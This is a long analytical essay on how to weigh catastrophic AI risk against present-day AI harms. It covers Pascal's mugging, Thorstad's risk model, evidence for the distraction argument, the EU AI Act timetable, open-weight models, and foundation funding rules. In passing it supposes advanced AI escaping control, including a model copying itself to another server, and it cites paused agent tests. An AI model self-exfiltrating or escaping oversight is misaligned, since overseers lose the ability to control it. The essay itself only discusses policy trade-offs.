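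The comparison with voting makes AI safety work look somewhat better supported than it is. We know how votes determine a result, and past elections and polls give some idea of how often one vote could matter. We have much less evidence for a claim that a programme lowers the risk by 1 in 10 million. The programme might do nothing, or it might help companies build dangerous systems sooner. If 1 in 10 billion is as plausible an estimate as 1 in 10 million, the programme's value could be 820 expected lives or less than one.

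The size of the stakes matters too. If we count only the 8.2 billion people alive today, a programme that lowers the risk by less than 1 in 8.2 billion saves less than one life in expectation, and nobody can raise that figure by promising a larger payoff. If we count the 10^16 future lives in Bostrom's later work, a reduction a million times smaller is still worth more than one life. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks Pascal for a pint, and his argument relies not on magic but on the infinitesimal chance that an everyday act will affect humanity's long-term future. The objection is therefore strongest against people who use a vast number of future lives to justify something with almost no chance of working, and much weaker against someone who wants to lower a 3% risk to people now alive by a measurable amount.

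### Shrinking a noisy estimate

Pascal also trusts his own calculations too much. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2011 that we should combine a rough estimate of a huge benefit with what we already knew about how much good similar projects do, and give the estimate less weight the rougher it is. *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell, 2022) continues Bostrom's story along similar lines, with a friend who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities.

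Suppose the benefits of projects of a certain kind follow a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 10, so about 95% of them fall between −20 and 20. This is our prior, meaning what we believe before we look at the new project. Its backers estimate a benefit of 1,000, but the estimate has a standard error of 1,000. If the errors also follow a bell curve, the adjusted estimate is:

1,000 × 10² ÷ (10² + 1,000²) ≈ 0.1

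The backers' figure has shrunk to a ten-thousandth of its size. If the estimate had a standard error of only 10, it would shrink to 500. The adjustment also protects Pascal against larger promises, as long as the error grows along with the claim:

| Claimed benefit | Standard error | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 5 |
| 100 | 100 | about 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | about 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | about 0.01 |

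Weak evidence does lower the estimate we should use here. If most projects achieve little, a weak reason to think that one achieves a great deal should leave us close to our original view that it probably achieves little. This differs from the case of the two urns, where not knowing the mix of balls gave us no reason to think red was less likely.

The shrinkage depends heavily on the bell curve, which has thin tails. On this prior, a true benefit of 1,000 is 100 standard deviations from the average and has a chance of less than 1 in 10^2,000, so the prior all but rules out the claim before any evidence is considered. If instead 1 project in 1,000 is worth 1,000 and the rest follow the same bell curve, the same rough estimate shrinks to about 1.7, which is 17 times as much. If 1 project in 100 is that good, it shrinks to about 16.

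The campaign to eradicate smallpox was one such project. It cost about $300 million, and the disease had killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. Nobody knows how often work on AI safety achieves something comparable, so people using the same method can get very different answers. The method is most useful as a reason to seek better evidence about a programme before putting a lot of money into it. It doesn't show that the danger itself is small, because a reasonable prior for the danger needn't be close to zero.

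### Why a higher risk may not raise the value of reducing it

People who want to reduce existential risk often say that the risk is high and that reducing it has astronomical value because so many future lives are at stake. The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* (2023) that the first claim weakens the second. If the risk is high in every century, humanity probably won't last long, so there are fewer future lives to save.

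His simplest model, which he takes from Toby Ord, has three assumptions. Every century that humanity survives is worth the same amount, *v*. Every century carries the same risk of extinction, *r*. Extinction ends everything of value. Now suppose we can cut this century's risk by a fraction *f*, without affecting later centuries:

1. If humanity survives this century, it gets the value of this century plus that of any later ones it survives. On average this comes to 1/*r* centuries, for the same reason that it takes six rolls of a die on average to get a six. So surviving is worth *v*/*r*.
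2. The cut lowers the risk from *r* to (1 − *f*)*r*, so the chance of surviving rises by *fr*.
3. The gain is *fr* × *v*/*r*, which equals *fv*.

The risk has cancelled out. A higher risk means that the same fractional cut saves humanity more often, but it also makes each rescue worth less. Here is what happens when we halve this century's risk:

| Risk per century | Increase in the chance of survival | Value of surviving | Gain |
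|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 percentage points | 5*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 2% | 1 percentage point | 50*v* | 0.5*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.1 percentage points | 500*v* | 0.5*v* |

Even removing this century's risk altogether gains only *v*, the value of one century. That is still a great deal. If the population stays at 8.2 billion, cutting the risk by a thousandth is worth 820 million years of life. But a very small cut no longer has astronomical value. In Thorstad's example, cutting the risk by one trillionth is worth about ten months of one person's life, and lifting several people out of poverty might well do more good.

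If we measure the reduction in risk in percentage points, a higher starting risk weakens his opponents' case. Lowering the risk by one point gains 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% per century, but 0.5*v* when it is 2%.

The cancellation depends on counting future centuries. If we count only people alive now, extinction would take 8.2 billion lives no matter how long humanity would otherwise have lasted, so cutting the risk by a given fraction saves more lives in expectation when the risk is higher. Cutting a 3% risk by a tenth saves about 25 million expected lives, while cutting a 0.38% risk by a tenth saves about 3 million. Thorstad's result weakens the argument from future generations but doesn't change the expected deaths among people alive today.

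The model's assumptions are very simple, and he tries several others. Later centuries could be worth more than this one because more people live better lives. If the value of a century grows steadily, so that the tenth is worth ten times as much as the first, a fractional cut gains *fv*/*r*. If it grows with the square, so that the tenth is worth 100 times as much, the gain is *fv*(2 − *r*)/*r*². These are the results for cutting this century's risk by a tenth:

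| Risk per century | Constant value | Steady growth | Growth with the square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.1*v* | 0.5*v* | 4.5*v* |
| 2% | 0.1*v* | 5*v* | 495*v* |
| 0.2% | 0.1*v* | 50*v* | 49,950*v* |

Growth in value can make the gain enormous, but mostly for people who think the risk is low. We might also try to reduce the risk in every future century at once, perhaps by founding lasting institutions. With constant value and a risk of 20% per century, cutting the risk by 10% in every century gains only five-ninths of *v*, while cutting it by 90% gains 45*v*. An institution would have to work extraordinarily well for a very long time to achieve either.

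### If the danger passes

The most promising reply is that the risk won't stay the same. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that technological civilisations might pass through a "time of perils", when they can destroy themselves but haven't yet learned how not to. Those that get through are much safer afterwards. If humanity is in such a period, surviving it could lead to a very long future, and a high risk now would make reducing it more valuable.

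Suppose the risk is 20% a century during the dangerous period and 1 in 10,000 a century afterwards, and we can cut this century's risk by a thousandth. The same derivation as before gives the gain, except that surviving is now worth much more. If the danger ends with this century, surviving is worth 10,000*v*. The cut raises the chance of survival by 0.02 percentage points, so it gains 2*v*, compared with 0.001*v* if the risk stays at 20% forever. If the danger lasts longer, the gain falls quickly, because humanity must also survive the remaining dangerous centuries:

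| Length of the dangerous period | Gain from cutting this century's risk by a thousandth |
|---|---|
| 1 century | 2*v* |
| 5 centuries | 0.8*v* |
| 20 centuries | 0.03*v* |
| 50 centuries | 0.001*v* |

So the reply works only if the risk falls soon, falls very far, and stays low for thousands of centuries. If the risk dropped after this century but stayed at 1% a century, the gain would be only 0.02*v*. Thorstad thinks the claim that risk will fall this way is not well supported.

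AI gives some reason to expect such a fall. The most dangerous time might be when people first build systems more capable than themselves. If they learn to control those systems, the knowledge might last, and the systems might help guard against other dangers such as engineered diseases. But developers keep releasing new models, and someone could build an unsafe one long after others had learned to build them safely. All other sources of extinction would also have to become rare, including technologies nobody has thought of yet.

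*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, quotes Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of lasting a billion years. If the risk of extinction stayed at 20% a century, the chance of surviving even 100 centuries would be about 1 in 5 billion. Someone who accepts a 20% risk this century and also gives humanity a 10% chance of lasting a billion years must therefore expect the risk to fall very far.

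Even a sceptic might think there is a 1% chance that risk will fall quickly and stay low. In the example above, that chance would raise the value of the cut from 0.001*v* to about 0.02*v*. If the later risk were 1 in 10 million a century, the same 1% chance would raise the value to about 20*v*. If we imagined an even safer future, a much smaller chance of reaching it could decide the matter, just as the mugger made a smaller chance enough by promising Pascal more happy days.

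## Whether concern about one risk takes from the other

The risk of a future AI catastrophe can deserve some attention and still get too much. *Nature*'s 2023 editorial, like Timnit Gebru and many other critics, argues that it does get too much, because talk of catastrophe draws time and money away from people whom AI is hurting now. This is a claim about cause and effect, so multiplying probabilities can't settle it.

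A fall in the share of attention given to present harms doesn't prove that concern about catastrophe has distracted from them. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends ten days a year on AI, all of them on present harms. Its members then become alarmed about a catastrophe and spend 20 days on AI, eight of them on catastrophe. Present harms now get 60% of the committee's AI work instead of 100%, but they get 12 days instead of ten. If the committee had kept to ten days and given four to catastrophe, the share would also be 60%, but present harms would have lost four days. Even an increase in days doesn't rule out distraction, because the committee might have spent 15 days on present harms if nobody had mentioned catastrophe. Good evidence is hard to get because nobody can observe what the committee would have done in that case.

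### The argument in premises

Swoboda and colleagues set out the distraction argument like this:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:
   - It increases hype about AI and investment in it.
   - Technology executives dominate the debate on AI policy while arguing that they should regulate themselves.
   - AI companies frame public discussion around future risks.
   - Politicians aim their laws at AI that doesn't exist yet.
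2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today.

Therefore talk of existential risk distracts from the harm AI does today.

For each effect attributed to talk of existential risk, we can ask whether it is happening, whether the talk causes it, and whether it would distract anyone from present-day harms. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT excited investors and worried other people at the same time. Industry executives are prominent in the debate, but they have also been prominent in debates about tobacco and energy, where they usually played down the risks.

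The evidence for the other two effects is weaker still. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, the company's head called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, which addressed the present problem rather than shifting attention to future risks. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models.

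Swoboda and colleagues conclude that the argument's claims are "largely unsupported", though they accept that some trade-offs may exist. For example, removing biased and toxic material from training data might help with present harms but do nothing to prevent an AI takeover.

They are right that critics have mostly asserted these causal claims without testing them. But one of the seven, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter and has a stake in the answer. Their examples show that politicians and companies still deal with present harms, but not that they do as much about them as they otherwise would have. A critic could point out that California's legislators spent months on a bill on catastrophic AI risks that Newsom then vetoed.

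Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) side with the critics in *AI going rogue?*, a review of 81 academic papers on existential risk from AI. They argue that the speculative claims in this literature hinder regulation of the harms AI does now. As evidence that such claims already shape policy, they cite the California bill and a 2023 speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction. They also point out that Yoshua Bengio, a prominent advocate of taking the risk seriously, became chair of a group working on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

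These are good examples of influence, but they don't show displacement. For that, Bareis and colleagues would need a case such as a bill on biased algorithms that was dropped from the timetable to make room for a bill on catastrophe. They also credit the ties between Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and Vice President JD Vance with helping to move existential risk to the centre of American policymaking, which is odd because Andreessen has loudly attacked such fears.

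### Five headlines

The most direct test of the distraction argument is an experiment on public opinion. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online studies with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

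Each study had three main treatment groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about existential risks from AI. A second read about immediate risks, a third read about benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi kept the style the same by having ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated outcomes on up to three measures: whether AI could cause them (capability), how likely they were within ten years (likelihood), and how significant they would be if they happened (impact).

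The headlines about existential risk did make people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third. (A ten-point version of the question in the third study gave a less certain rise of 0.31.) If the distraction argument were right, ratings of immediate risks should have fallen. This is what happened to them:

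| Rating of immediate risks | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A *P* value is the chance of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. The adjustment is needed because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If none of the 69 effects were real, we would still expect three or four to pass the usual 5% test by luck.

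Only one result suggests that reading about existential risk distracts people from present harms. In the second study, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that just missed the 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The third study repeated the test with more people, each of whom rated every statement instead of one picked at random, and found a small rise. The range implied by its unadjusted *P* value runs from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. So the headlines probably didn't have a large effect on how seriously people took present harms, but they could have had a small one in either direction.

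The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* overstates the evidence when it calls the finding "rather definitive" and says that reading about existential risk clearly increased concern about immediate harms. Only the first study found a clear increase, and the evidence for it weakened when Hoes and Gilardi tested it again.

People in the third study rated immediate risks as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI was more capable of causing them, but they gave both about the same score for impact. This may partly reflect the scale, since someone who gives mass job losses nine out of ten can rate human extinction only one point higher.

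### From worry to money

A survey respondent can rate both kinds of risk eight out of ten without lowering either score, but a foundation can't give the same dollar to two charities, and a legislature can't debate two bills in the same hour. The studies also measured opinions after a single set of headlines, not after years of news coverage.

The comparison with a control group doesn't test one way distraction could work. If a newspaper prints five stories about extinction instead of five about wrongful arrests, readers lose the stories about arrests. People in the experiment who read about existential risk lost nothing, because the control group read nothing. Hoes is more cautious than the paper's title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present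 problems.

Arvind Narayanan, who had made the distraction argument himself, publicly withdrew it when the paper came out, saying he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. In comments quoted in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, he distinguishes two versions of the argument, one about individual opinions and the other about the coalitions that lobby governments. He thinks the evidence has gone against both. Since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, he says, people working on AI safety and people working on AI ethics have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they have generally been unwilling to work together. His view carries some weight because he still criticizes policy based on extinction forecasts.

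Concern about present harms could also take attention and resources from speculative risks. According to the same blog post, concern about AI ethics has hurt work on preventing catastrophe, because American officials who dislike AI ethics now distrust anything called "safety". A commenter adds that Hoes and Gilardi's result doesn't show whether worry about present harms reduces worry about extinction. Someone who thinks bias is the real problem may take money or talented people away from work on controlling advanced AI.

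People who campaign about catastrophe also have a practical reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that the public becomes more concerned about AI when campaigners mention jobs, relationships and mental health, and that warnings about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure. They work for advocacy and campaigning organisations, so they have direct experience of the problem but also a stake in the answer. If they are right, a campaign against catastrophe may devote much of its publicity to present harms.

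For evidence about money and policy, Swoboda and colleagues rely a good deal on an analysis that Grunewald published in 2023. It covers the months after March of that year, when the pause letter and the extinction statement put existential risk in the news. Searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias rose over that period. Major funders of work on present harms kept giving, as these Ford Foundation grants show:

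| Recipient | Grant made in 2021 | Grant made in August 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | $0.57 million over five years | $1.33 million over three years |
| DAIR, Gebru's institute | $1 million over three years | $1.1 million over two years |

The first organisation's annual grant roughly quadrupled, and the second's rose by about two-thirds. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies also promised more than $200 million for work on present harms. Biden's executive order, issued two days earlier, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as larger dangers.

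This evidence counts against the strongest form of the distraction argument, in which attention to catastrophe leaves little for anything else, but it doesn't rule out a milder effect. Interest in every aspect of AI was growing in 2023, so present harms could have received more attention than before but less than they would have otherwise. Foundations may also have chosen their grants months before the extinction statement came out.

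Grunewald used a statistical model of Google searches to try to account for the general growth of interest in AI. Interest in existential risk had no clear effect on searches for most other topics. When that interest rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by about 0.3 standard deviations, but searches for copyright fell by the same amount. The model assumes that no hidden factor affected both kinds of search, which is unlikely because a lawsuit or a new product could easily have changed both. Search data also may not reflect how regulators decide which companies to investigate.

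The UK's AI Safety Summit was the clearest sign in 2023 that concern about speculative risks was crowding out attention to present-day harms. Three of its four round tables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle the other harms. That division of labour is reasonable if those bodies do address those harms.

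### A narrower report

The International AI Safety Report raises the same question. Its 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues dropped all four to focus on "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable AI. Over 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers for that edition, so a government could easily treat its subjects as a list of what matters.

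Bengio and colleagues give three reasons. They had consulted widely, they thought careful analysis would be especially valuable where uncertainty was high, and they wanted to complement other work, including that of a new United Nations scientific panel that considers the broader effects of AI. They didn't argue that bias or privacy mattered less.

Uncertainty isn't a very good reason for leaving out bias, because the extent of that harm is uncertain too, and a careful summary of what researchers know would also help there. Dividing the work with the UN panel is a better reason, but whether anything is lost depends on how good the panel's work is.

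The narrower report covers future harms but still includes present-day issues such as scams, fabricated intimate images and the job market. It is an example of experts giving some present harms less space, but it doesn't show that people working on bias lost money or influence as a result.

### What the European Union delayed

The timetable of the EU's AI Act looks at first more like a case of concern about speculative risks taking attention from present harms. The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring or border control, and for general-purpose models like the ones behind chatbots. The high-risk rules deal largely with present harms, including mistakes in biometric systems such as facial recognition. They were due to apply from August 2026, but in June the EU put them off by more than a year. The EU's powers over general-purpose models took effect in August as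 planned.

| Date | What begins |
|---|---|
| August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; new transparency rules |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on certain AI systems involving intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material; watermarking duties |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems inside products such as lifts and toys |

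According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the Commission's new powers let it demand documents, get access to a model to test it, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine the company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Someone who believes the distraction argument might conclude that Europe acted on hypothetical dangers and left job applicants and migrants waiting.

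The Commission's stated reason for the delay was that technical standards and other support should be ready before the high-risk rules began, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*. The delay was also part of a much wider effort to simplify EU law. EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a notice from the EU's diplomatic service, lists ten packages of changes, including some on agriculture and chemicals, which worry about extinction from AI doesn't explain.

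The politics fit that explanation. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports that several groups in the Parliament thought the changes to the AI Act didn't go far enough, while the Greens and The Left complained that the EU had "yielded to blackmail" by reopening the Act. These groups disagreed about how much to regulate companies, and people who want lighter rules on hiring software often want lighter rules on advanced models too.

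The rules also mix present and future concerns. 1848's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* notes that providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Enforcement of the bans on manipulative systems and unfair social scoring began on the same day in August. The law that delayed the high-risk rules also added two new bans for December 2026, which Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) describes. One targets "nudify" apps, which were among the clearest present harms, and even the Greens and The Left welcomed it.

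The timing alone is weak evidence of a trade-off. As Soares (2026) points out in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, the powers over models had been scheduled for years, and the duties they enforce already applied. Connecting the two decisions would require evidence, for example, that officials who could have finished the high-risk standards worked on the code of practice for models instead.

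Staff shortages could from now on make work on one kind of risk take time from work on the other. The Commission's AI Office supervises the makers of general-purpose models, and it also enforces the transparency rules and the bans when a company builds an AI product on its own model. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and called for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. An inspector who spends a month testing whether a model could help with a cyberattack can't spend that month investigating a chatbot that manipulates its users. More inspectors would ease the problem, so anyone worried about either risk has a reason to ask for them.

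### Shared causes and shared remedies

Several writers think it's a mistake to treat the two concerns as rivals. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019) that the connections between them deserved more attention. The health-care algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness is a good example. Its goal was badly specified, and the usual argument that people could lose control of advanced AI also starts with badly specified goals.

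In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (2020), Carina Prunkl (a co-author of Swoboda's paper) and Jess Whittlestone object that the labels "near-term" and "long-term" conflate four distinctions: whether the AI exists yet, how long its effects last, how certain they are, and how extreme they are. The risk of AI helping with biological weapons, for example, involves systems that exist now, but the harm is uncertain and possibly extreme.

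Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher, in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023), argue that people should assess a risk separately from the politics around it. They fear that the quarrel over short- and long-term risks could leave both unmanaged.

When a present-day harm and a speculative risk have the same cause, the same remedy often helps with both. If a law lets outside researchers examine a model, one team can test it for racial bias and another for the ability to break into computers. Rules that make companies report accidents and protect employees who speak up also help with both kinds of risk. Each risk still needs its own test, because an audit that compares error rates for Black and White patients won't show whether a model would copy itself to another server.

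In another version of the argument, present harms are part of the path to catastrophe. One example is Atoosa Kasirzadeh's "accumulative" catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken a society until a shock destroys it. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) proposes that existing AI could make other catastrophes more likely. The term "existential risk factor" comes from Toby Ord and means something that might not destroy humanity itself but raises the chance that something else will, or weakens our ability to respond. The standard example is a war between great powers, because it might lead the countries involved to use nuclear or biological weapons.

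They describe several ways in which AI could do this by changing who has power over whom:

- Governments that fear falling behind in AI may cut corners on safety, stop cooperating and build autonomous weapons. That makes war between them more likely.
- Technology companies may become too powerful to regulate. When Australia proposed in 2021 that platforms should pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine.
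- Facial recognition and other surveillance tools give governments more knowledge of their citizens and more power over them.

None of this requires AI that is smarter than people. Even a small increase in risk could matter. If AI raised the chance that a war kills everyone this century from 1% to 1.1% (invented numbers), the increase would amount to 8.2 million expected deaths.

But nobody has measured such an increase, and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen call their proposal a hypothesis. They also say almost nothing about how AI might reduce these risks, because they aren't trying to estimate its overall effect. AI might help governments verify a weapons treaty, for example, so the true figure could be below 1%.

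The argument also ranks present harms by how much they contribute to the collapse of civilisation, which is uncomfortable. It gives a good reason to work on surveillance and the concentration of power, but little reason to address wrongful arrests like that of Robert Williams, who had a claim against the Detroit police even though his arrest didn't make collapse any more likely.

### Limits on open-weight models

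The blog post *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that measures against one kind of risk mostly help with the other or don't affect it. It allows two exceptions: limited resources, and short-term fixes that stop working as AI improves. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and change, are a harder case.

Someone worried about catastrophe has good reasons to want limits on the most capable open models, because users can strip out the safeguards and the developer can't take back the copies. OpenAI was able to pause its tests in July 2026 because its agents ran on its own systems. If a criminal group had been running an open model on its own machines, no company could have paused it.

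Many people who work on present harms have good reasons to oppose the same limits on open models. Researchers can study an open model for bias without asking a company's permission. That would have helped the many outsiders who never got access to hospital software. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' records to anyone else. Open models also give small firms and poorer countries an alternative to renting AI from a few large companies. Gebru and her co-authors complained in 2023 of the concentration of power in those companies, among other harms.

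But even on open models, people concerned about the same kind of risk can disagree. Some of the tools used to make fake sexual images are adapted from open image models, so a campaigner against those images may want tighter limits on such models. Someone who fears that a few companies or governments could use AI to seize lasting power may see open models as a protection against catastrophe.

One compromise is to restrict only the models that tests show would give substantial help with weapons or major cyberattacks. Researchers and hospitals could keep using weaker open models, while the restrictions would cover the stronger ones, which pose most of the danger from misuse. This would reduce the conflict for a while, but as AI improves, more models will cross any fixed threshold, and the companies that keep the strongest ones to themselves will gain an advantage over everyone else. Requiring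 those companies to give outside researchers access would address the auditing problem, but customers would still depend on the companies.

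## Ways of weighing the two

Suppose a foundation has $100 million to spend on reducing harm from AI and must choose one of three programmes:

- **A** helps patients challenge wrongful refusals of care by automated systems. It is certain to prevent 500 deaths.
- **B** pays for research on controlling advanced AI. It lowers the chance of human extinction by some amount *d*, which nobody knows.
- **C** pays inspectors to test AI systems for both kinds of problem. It prevents 300 deaths and lowers the chance of extinction by half as much as B, or *d*/2.

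All the figures are invented. Two people who agree on every one of them can still choose different programmes, because they use different rules.

### Expected value

With 8.2 billion people alive, B prevents 8.2 billion × *d* expected deaths. This is more than 500, making B better than A, if *d* is greater than 500 ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 6 in 100 million. If the chance of extinction is 3%, B has to remove only about 1/500,000 of that chance. B might not achieve even that, since the research might achieve nothing.

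B might also do harm, for example by helping companies build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose it is 55% likely to lower the risk by *d* and 45% likely to raise it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 0.55*d* − 0.45*d*, or 0.1*d*, so the threshold for *d* is ten times higher, at about 6 in 10 million. If the chances were 50% each, no value of *d* would be large enough.

A break-even point is useful even to someone who can't put a number on *d*. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis in *‘We simply do not know’*, an essay on making decisions without probabilities. A regulation that costs $100 million and has benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion is worth adopting, even if we don't know how likely any figure in that range is. If experts agreed that *d* was between 10 and 500 in 100 million, the foundation could likewise prefer B to A without settling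 on a number, but it couldn't if the range were 0 to 12 in 100 million.

Here are the expected deaths that each programme prevents for three values of *d*:

| *d*, in 100 million | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 500 | 246 | 423 |
| 6 | 500 | 492 | 546 |
| 12 | 500 | 984 | 792 |

C prevents 200 fewer certain deaths than A, so it is better than A only if its effect on extinction risk makes up for them. This requires 4.1 billion × *d* to be more than 200, so *d* must be above about 4.9 in 100 million. C prevents 300 more certain deaths than B but reduces extinction risk by half as much, so it is better than B only if 4.1 billion × *d* is less than 300, or *d* is below about 7.3 in 100 million. C is therefore the best of the three only if *d* is between about 4.9 and 7.3 in 100 million, and nobody can measure *d* that precisely.

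C is the best option in that range because its inspectors do two jobs at once. If the foundation instead gave A and B $50 million each, and half the money did half the good, it would prevent 250 deaths and lower the risk by *d*/2. That result is the average of A and B, so it can't be better than both. In practice, half the money often does more than half the good, because a sensible charity funds its best projects first. This is a good reason to split a large budget.

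### Minimax regret

Now suppose the foundation knows only that *d* is either 0 or 12 in 100 million, and it doesn't want to guess which is more likely. It could use minimax regret, a rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951:

1. For each value of *d*, find the programme that would prevent the most deaths.
2. Work out how far each of the others would fall short of it. That shortfall is the regret.
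3. Choose the programme whose largest regret is smallest.

If *d* is 0, A is the best choice and prevents 500 deaths. If *d* is 12 in 100 million, B is the best choice and prevents 984.

| Programme | Regret if *d* is 0 | Regret if *d* is 12 in 100 million | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 484 | 484 |
| B | 500 | 0 | 500 |
| C | 200 | 192 | 200 |

By this rule the foundation should choose C, which is close to the best choice for both values of *d*, though not the best for either. The rule would also favour splitting the money evenly between A and B over giving it all to one of them.

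Minimax regret doesn't require probabilities, but its result depends heavily on the range of possible values for *d*. It would favour A if the highest possible *d* were below about 8.5 in 100 million, and B if it were above about 19.5 in 100 million. So people who can't agree on the likely value of *d* have to agree on its highest possible value, which may be no easier.

Adding a programme that nobody would choose can also change the answer. For example, a fourth programme might prevent 1,000 deaths if *d* is 0 and none if *d* is 12 in 100 million. The largest regrets would then be 500 for A, 1,000 for B, 700 for C and 984 for the new programme. The foundation should now choose A rather than C, although neither has changed.

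The foundation could instead treat the two values of *d* as equally likely. C would then also be best by expected value, preventing an expected 546 deaths. But Sunstein calls this way of filling in missing probabilities "essentially arbitrary". If the foundation added 1 in 100 million as a third possible value of *d* and treated all three as equally likely, A would be best.

### What the example leaves out

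The example counts only deaths, but most well-documented present harms are things like false debts, wrongful arrests and fabricated images. A programme that prevented thousands of these might save no lives. To compare it with B, the foundation would need to decide how many false debts are as bad as one death, and there's no agreed way to do that. The example also undervalues B if B would help prevent disasters short of extinction.

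The foundation might have better options than any of these. A prevents one death for every $200,000. If another charity could prevent one for $5,000, the same $100 million would prevent 20,000 deaths, and B would need to lower the risk by about 240 in 100 million to match that.

Counting future generations has the opposite effect. With Bostrom's figure of 10^16 future lives, the bar for B falls to 5 in 100 trillion. The answer therefore depends far more on how we count future people than on whether we use expected value or minimax regret.

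### Precaution

Many people would rather take precautions than calculate the risks. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a rule that governments adopted in Rio de Janeiro in 1992. Under this rule, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures. The rule is hard to object to, but it doesn't specify which measures are cost-effective, which is a large part of the disagreement about AI.

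Stronger versions of the precautionary principle place the burden of proof on whoever creates a possible risk, and require regulation even if nobody can show that significant harm is likely. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein objects that this rule leads "in no directions at all", because every option creates some risk, including doing nothing. Anyone who applied it consistently to AI would have to reject both halting development, since patients might die whom better medical software would have saved, and continuing it, since that might end in catastrophe.

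*The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006) gives three reasons for taking special precautions against the worst outcomes. People sometimes fail to appreciate how large the expected loss from a catastrophe is. Politicians delay when a precaution costs money now and its benefits lie far in the future. And sometimes nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, which is called Knightian uncertainty. Correcting the first two problems would only bring precautions up to the level that expected value already justifies, so the case for going further depends on the third.

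When you don't know how likely the outcomes are, the usual rule is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein quotes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. One option will either give you $100 or get you shot. The other will give you either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Without knowing the odds, the second option looks much better.

Maximin is less helpful to the foundation. If the foundation considers only the deaths its own money prevents, the worst results are 500 deaths prevented for A, 0 for B and 300 for C, so it should choose A. Maximin can therefore favour the programme that ignores catastrophe, although it sounds like an argument for working on catastrophe. But if the foundation considers what could happen to the world, maximin gives no answer, because none of the programmes removes the danger and the worst outcome is extinction whichever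 one it chooses.

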